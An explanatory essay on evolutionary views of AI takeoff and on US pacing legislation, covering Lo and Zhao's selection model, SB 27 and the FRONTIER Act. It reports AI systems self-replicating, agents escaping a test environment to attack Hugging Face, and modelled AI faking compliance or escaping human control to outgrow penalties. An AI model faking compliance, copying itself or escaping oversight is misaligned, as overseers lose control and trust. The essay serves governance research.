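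Müller and colleagues show how close they think the danger is by citing one study in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and another in which AI systems copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution didn't produce this ability, but say that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry doesn't discuss these experiments in his answer, though he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

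The break-in at Hugging Face is also evidence that AI can escape control, but coordinated misbehaviour is an example of natural selection only if copies of the AI inherit it and it helps them multiply.

The April paper had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the ancestors of the COVID-19 virus had been through hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, while AI had been through none. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood their point, which was that people had known how such a disease could arise and could have regulated the risks. Boudry doubts this, since many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. His original objection is more relevant to evolution, but it overlooks that a model can learn to break into computers during training, whereas a virus has to evolve its ability to spread.

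The reply also invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry responds that forgoing a technology also does harm, and blames the principle for deaths after countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine and for pollution from fossil fuels used in place of nuclear power. He is still open to regulating unacceptable risks. This part of the dispute is about how to act under uncertainty, so resolving it wouldn't show what selection favours.

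Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, through an accident or a malicious release, and agrees that attempts to remove it would select for hardier strains. He expects a lasting arms race, like the one between computer viruses and security companies, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He recognises that early humans were an exception, since they drove several species of large animal to extinction, but feral AI would have to compete with obedient AI instead of with large, dumb animals. This is reassuring only if the defenders' AI is roughly as capable as the feral kind and stays obedient, and the three authors doubt that breeders can keep increasingly capable AI obedient.

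### A model of people and AI evolving together

Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour AI that benefits people. They model interacting human and AI populations, in which a lineage is a group of AI systems with the same policy, such as the running copies of one model family. They call a system aligned if it uses a fraction c of its resources to do something useful for people, and self-directed if it uses all its resources to copy itself.

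If aligned systems make people richer, and people then buy more computers for AI in general, self-directed systems benefit equally without using any of their resources to help people. Dependence on people therefore isn't enough for selection to favour alignment, because people also have to support the particular systems that help them.

One opportunity comes after a disaster. In each AI generation there is a probability p that a shared failure, such as a fault in the lineage's parameters, disables all its systems. Suppose that people restore only the aligned ones and that the lineage can't restore itself. Selection then favours this mixture of behaviour:

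aligned share = p ÷ c, up to a maximum of 1

If failures have a 2% chance and alignment reduces growth by 10%, selection favours a lineage in which 20% of systems are aligned. A lineage with no aligned systems would grow fastest until the first failure and then die out. A fully aligned lineage would survive, but would give up too much growth for protection it rarely needed.

Even a 20% share for aligned systems requires ideal conditions. If people restore 95% of aligned systems and mistakenly restore 5% of self-directed ones, the aligned share falls to about 15%. If the self-directed lineage can also restore its own systems, with a tenth of people's capacity, the share falls to about 4%. Aligned systems disappear if people's accuracy is below about 86% or, however accurate people are, if the lineage's capacity reaches about a fifth of theirs.

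Regular rewards can achieve much more than occasional rescue. Suppose alignment uses up 10% of a system's normal resources and people can tell aligned systems from self-directed ones 95% of the time. A reward worth just over 11% of those resources then makes selection favour full alignment, because aligned systems receive it 95% of the time and self-directed ones only 5%, which is enough to make up for the resources alignment uses. This weakens Hendrycks's argument about returning favours. People needn't match AI in ability, provided that they control something AI needs to reproduce and can tell which systems deserve it.

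Both conditions could fail over time. A lineage might put resources into restoring itself, and once this protects it more than putting the same resources into alignment, selection abruptly stops favouring alignment. A growing AI population could also spread people's limited help too thinly. People may stop making the effort to judge AI systems, because they benefit from aligned AI even if they leave the judging to others.

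Partial alignment may also be too little for people to survive. In one set of simulations, the human population was safe only if the aligned share of AI rose above 32%. The share passed that threshold within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs, which all started from the same conditions and differed only in their random failures. Early failures helped people by slowing the growth of AI while people's capacity to restore it increased. If AI couldn't restore itself at all, it couldn't drive the human population to zero, because its own numbers would collapse as people became scarcer.

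Lo and Zhao also test whether imperfect control selects for escape. In this test, people penalise systems they judge to be self-directed by making fewer copies of them, but they misjudge 10% of systems. Genuine compliance reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking compliance reduces it by 15%, and escaping to computers outside human control reduces it by 20%. The table shows each type's growth relative to that of a self-directed system without any penalty, which is set to 1.

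| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking compliance | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Compliance grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a lower penalty, systems that ignore the rules do better. With a higher one, compliant systems lose so much through mistaken judgements that faking compliance works better. So stronger control can backfire, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn, but imperfect control can succeed. If people misjudged 5% of systems instead of 10%, compliance would grow fastest at any penalty above about 11%.

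How much faking compliance holds a system back matters even more. If faking held a system back by less than the 10% that genuine compliance does, no penalty would make compliant systems grow fastest, even if people never punished one by mistake. This is a more exact form of the worry about breeding for intelligence, which is that more capable AI may find it easier to fake compliance than to comply.

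Alignment may also fade once human control ends. Suppose alignment reduces the number of copies a system makes by 5% per generation, failures are rare, and people stop favouring helpful systems. After fifty generations, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value. A reader of Boudry's essay expects AI bred for docility to stay fairly docile after going feral, because feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. The model suggests that inherited docility would help at first but wouldn't last if it reduced the number of copies.

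Nobody knows the real values of these quantities, and Lo and Zhao don't offer the thresholds as forecasts. They also assume, rather than derive, that self-directed AI slows human population growth. Their results about human extinction depend on this assumption, but their conclusion that shared benefits alone can't favour alignment does not.

### Evidence that would change minds

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but want measurable thresholds for it. They would assess the whole agentic system around a model, because the model's abilities alone don't reveal whether it can evolve.

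Boudry's view would be in doubt if AI systems copied themselves without human control for many generations and inherited differences predicted which ones survived. Evidence from AI that people still control would be harder to interpret. If open-weight models without safety training had more derivatives than others, for example, that would be selection, but Boudry could attribute it to what users want. A heritable trait that spread even though neither developers nor users wanted it would be much stronger evidence against his view.

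Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would have less reason to worry if more capable models were no harder to control. Researchers could train increasingly capable models to hide a forbidden behaviour, then measure how often independent evaluators find it. If the detection rate held steady or rose with capability, selecting for intelligence would not be eroding this form of control. If the rate fell steadily, Boudry's comparison with chess programs would give little reason for reassurance.

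Hendrycks's claim is partly about markets, so researchers could test it against sales and accident records. If companies lost customers after their AI harmed third parties, competition would favour safer systems, as it did with airlines. His argument would be stronger if the companies with the loosest restrictions grew fastest as a result. Boudry already sees progress in newer models' better scores on alignment tests. Those scores would support his case only if the models also behaved better when they had no sign that anyone was testing them.

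## What does the difference mean for governing takeoff?

Governments will probably have to act before researchers have the evidence to settle these disputes. They can intervene at four points, and each matters most on a different account of how AI grows:

- Copying matters most if AI goes feral, because natural selection can take over only if systems multiply without people's permission.
- Evaluation matters most if people remain the breeders, because their tests then decide which systems have successors.
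- The design of successors matters most if AI improves AI, because a regulator could interrupt the loop between one model and the next.
- Tempo matters most if progress accelerates, because people then have less and less time to check each new model.

A measure that would work if one account is right may be useless if another is. A ban on self-copying agents wouldn't slow an intelligence explosion in a laboratory whose staff approve every copy. A criminal could still release a self-copying agent despite a limit on how fast laboratories develop AI.

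### Copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and even Boudry supports it. The three also want regulators to treat the pieces people use to build new models as genetic material. These include adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour), fine-tunes (models given further training) and merged models.

Rana and Singh try to turn these ideas into something an inspector could check. They would ask whether an AI system and the software around it have five properties that together make a working evolutionary loop:

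- The system can start new copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something varies them, such as retraining, merging or self-modification.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at evading detection.
- The system can reach the outside world, for instance through a browser or a cloud computing account.

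Continual Harness is an agent that refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. These changes persist, but the agent would also have to make copies of itself before selection could act on them.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of everything a new version might inherit. If a harmful trait turned up in one agent, investigators could use the records to find which others had it. Developers could release an agent only if it couldn't acquire cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised, if they could revoke each variant, and if it passed shutdown tests they had specified in advance.

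These are mostly yes-or-no conditions, although Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds. Epidemiologists measure how many new cases each case causes, and a similar number could serve as a threshold here. Suppose an escaped agent copies itself every ten days, and defenders delete each copy after eight days on average. Each copy then makes an average of 0.8 new ones, and the outbreak dies out after about five copies per escaped agent, counting the original. If deletion takes twelve days, each copy makes 1.2 new ones, and the population grows about sixfold in ten generations. But an average below 1 isn't enough if a rare variant survives longer than the rest. Defenders would therefore have to measure variants separately, which is another use for lineage records.

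Records depend on developers' cooperation. Many developers on Hugging Face already name a model's parent, but criminals can't be expected to. A ban on release also doesn't cover accidents, and OpenAI's agents were still in a test environment when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face. Incident reporting would help. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would count both loss of control and the unauthorised copying of a model's parameters as critical safety incidents, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A new official in the Commerce Department would receive the reports.

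### Evaluation

The objective tests Harris recommends would score programs on a well-defined computational task. He adds that capping how much computing a program can earn may help. Choosing the task is difficult. Software can check whether a program multiplies matrices faster, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether a system will behave well when it is powerful and unsupervised. A developer who relies only on objective tests may therefore select only for ability.

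Lo and Zhao conclude instead that independent evaluation and oversight must keep pace with autonomous development. Their result is that when the target is wrong, extra search only speeds up convergence on it. They also cite earlier work in which stronger optimisation against a learned measure of quality widened the gap between the score and actual quality.

Independence between safety tests matters because developers can try again. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models. A developer who submits twenty unsafe variants has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If a second test also wrongly passes 5%, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, the chance that at least one variant passes both falls to about 5%. A second test with the same blind spot as the first would add nothing, even if a different organisation ran it. The tests also lose their independence once developers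 start training models to pass them.

There are now several proposals for outside evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines five principles for a possible federal law. Three concern evaluation: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. METR's study of Anthropic shows that access isn't enough by itself, because METR saw the evidence but the public mostly didn't.

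Three bills before Congress would go further by making evaluation a legal requirement. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them as they stood on December 4:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage** | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Introduced by one Democratic senator | Revised version, with no formal Republican backer |
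| **Who tests** | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| **Safety rules** | Government sets binding standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal standards |
| **Limits on the pace of development** | Yes | None reported | None reported |

All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's AI task force has already given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

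### The design of successors

Approval before release is a weak tool against an intelligence explosion, because a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it. Amodei's fourth principle addresses this internal use. He notes that AI companies have used AI to improve AI for years, mostly for mundane tasks such as writing code to filter data. He wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors, generation after generation, without human intervention or understanding.

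Under the proposed waiting period, a company that developed a model with significantly greater capabilities couldn't use it to improve future models for some time, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. With a 90-day wait, the company could complete only about four rounds of improvement a year, however fast the models worked. But the rule wouldn't limit how much each round achieved, and the company could continue its research with older models during the wait.

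Much also depends on the word "significantly". Ten successive improvements of 7% almost double a model's ability, and a company might argue that none of them is significant. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Under that assumption, his group's model predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait.

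Anthropic will try a shorter version. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on future models' capabilities. Lifland's group estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

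The SAFE AI Act takes a more flexible approach. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A California bill, SB 27, is closer to Amodei's proposal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the largest developers would have to wait a set period after last changing a model's parameters before using it to automate AI research. Any further training would restart the clock, so a company couldn't avoid the wait through a series of small updates. The company might still make progress by improving the code around an unchanged model, as AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine do. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

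### Tempo

In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among those who signed. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatories.

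The statement calls for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown now. OpenAI made the same distinction in its response, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company said the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to help build the tools.

Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He still opposes a pause, but his November plan would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

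Lifland prefers to cap the computing that companies use for AI research. A regulator could check compliance with such a cap without deciding how dangerous a model is. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, where research depends equally on labour and computing, halving the computing for experiments would cut research by 29%. If the cap also halved the number of AI researchers a company could run, research would fall by half. SB 27 includes such a cap, covering training, experiments and running AI agents.

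The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on what is slowed. Amodei says Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. He calls this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, since a six-week delay can hurt a company's competitive position even if its other research continues.

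In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track to what extent AI systems are doing AI research by themselves. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier".

### How much can happen in eighteen months?

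Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Whether that is a long time depends on how fast AI is improving. The table counts doublings in capability, however a regulator might measure it. In the last two rows, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, as in the growth model when r is 2 and AI does all the research.

| Length of doublings | Doublings in 18 months | Total growth |
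|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 1.5 | 2.8-fold |
| Always 3 months | 6 | 64-fold |
| 12 months at first, then shorter | 1.7 | 3.2-fold |
| 6 months at first, then shorter | 6.1 | 68-fold |

If capability doubled every 12 months, the regulator would face systems somewhat better than those Congress had in mind, but if it doubled every 3 months, the systems would be 64 times as capable and standards from the time of the debate might be useless.

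The second and last rows reach almost the same total after 18 months, but two months later, steady growth would have added less than one more doubling, while accelerating growth would have added almost five. A regulator couldn't tell the two cases apart from the 18-month total. It would need to know how long each doubling had taken, which is a good reason to start monitoring before the other rules take effect.

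If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would apply from July 2028, but the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models, but someone would have to recognise the danger first, and most of the evaluations that might reveal it would come later.

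Delays give an agency time to hire experts and write standards that can survive a legal challenge. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days for three sets of rules, which is two doublings if each takes three months. SB 27's pacing rules would begin on April 1, 2027, less than four months after the bill's introduction. In *RTFB* (2026), Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it poorly or too aggressively. Congress could tie stricter rules to measured progress instead of a date, so that they take effect sooner if doubling times get shorter.

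### Precaution and lost benefits

Müller and colleagues take the precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration of 1992, which applies it to "cost-effective measures". They go further than the declaration and think the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because the collapse of human society is possible.

Boudry objects that forgoing a technology also does harm, and he thinks the precautionary principle has a conservative bias and may be incoherent. He blames opposition to genetically modified crops for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth that Golden Rice, which supplies vitamin A, could have prevented. But he notes that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the principle, accepts a version of it for catastrophic and irreversible harms. Boudry still questions whether experts in machine learning are also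 experts on what it takes for a system to have goals of its own.

His objection works better against the stronger claim than against the Rio wording. The Rio wording requires measures to be cost-effective, so lost benefits already count against them. But preparing for the worst outcome gives no guidance when every option has a terrible worst case. For example, slowing down could leave the world without a cure for the next pandemic or let a dictatorship build the most powerful AI.

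The lost benefits could be very large. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose AI would eventually save ten million lives a year, and a new rule delays this by three months. About 2.5 million people would die who would otherwise have been saved. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would kill 3,200 times as many, so the rule would save more lives in expectation than the delay lost if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.03 percentage points.

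That threshold is low, but a three-month delay reduces the risk only if people use the time to find and fix problems. The calculation also leaves out any danger that the delay creates, such as a less careful developer taking the lead.

### Who writes the rules?

Critics also accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit themselves. Amodei mentions the accusation in his September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race. A slowdown might protect the leading company's position.

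The best evidence for the charge is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

The November plan is harder to explain as self-interest. A waiting period most hurts the company with the strongest model, because rivals can catch up while it waits. Amodei also says that federal law should leave states mostly free to go further and shouldn't weaken companies' liability for harm, in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). But audits and paperwork are easier for large companies to afford than for small ones. SB 27 deals with this by applying its pacing rules only to developers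 that spend more than a billion dollars a year on frontier research.

The risk of capture doesn't justify having no rules, but it does call for care about who writes them. In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen made this case in a letter to the Senate, which the advocacy group ARI (2026) published. The coalition asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government rather than by AI companies.

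### Rivals

In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that slows down alone loses ground. A law can solve this problem within one country because it binds every company at once, but no government can impose such a law on its rivals abroad.

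One of the reasons Amodei gives for opposing a pause is that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to restrict exports of AI technology while working with China on safety. Mowshowitz answers the objection about China by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

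Lifland thinks this underestimates how much time safety requires. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

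The two sides disagree mainly about how long the work on safety will take. If a few extra months are enough, the United States could take them alone. If it takes years, even the strictest of these bills would have to be part of an agreement with China. Preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents, which Kapoor and his co-authors consider the most neglected defence, doesn't require such an agreement.
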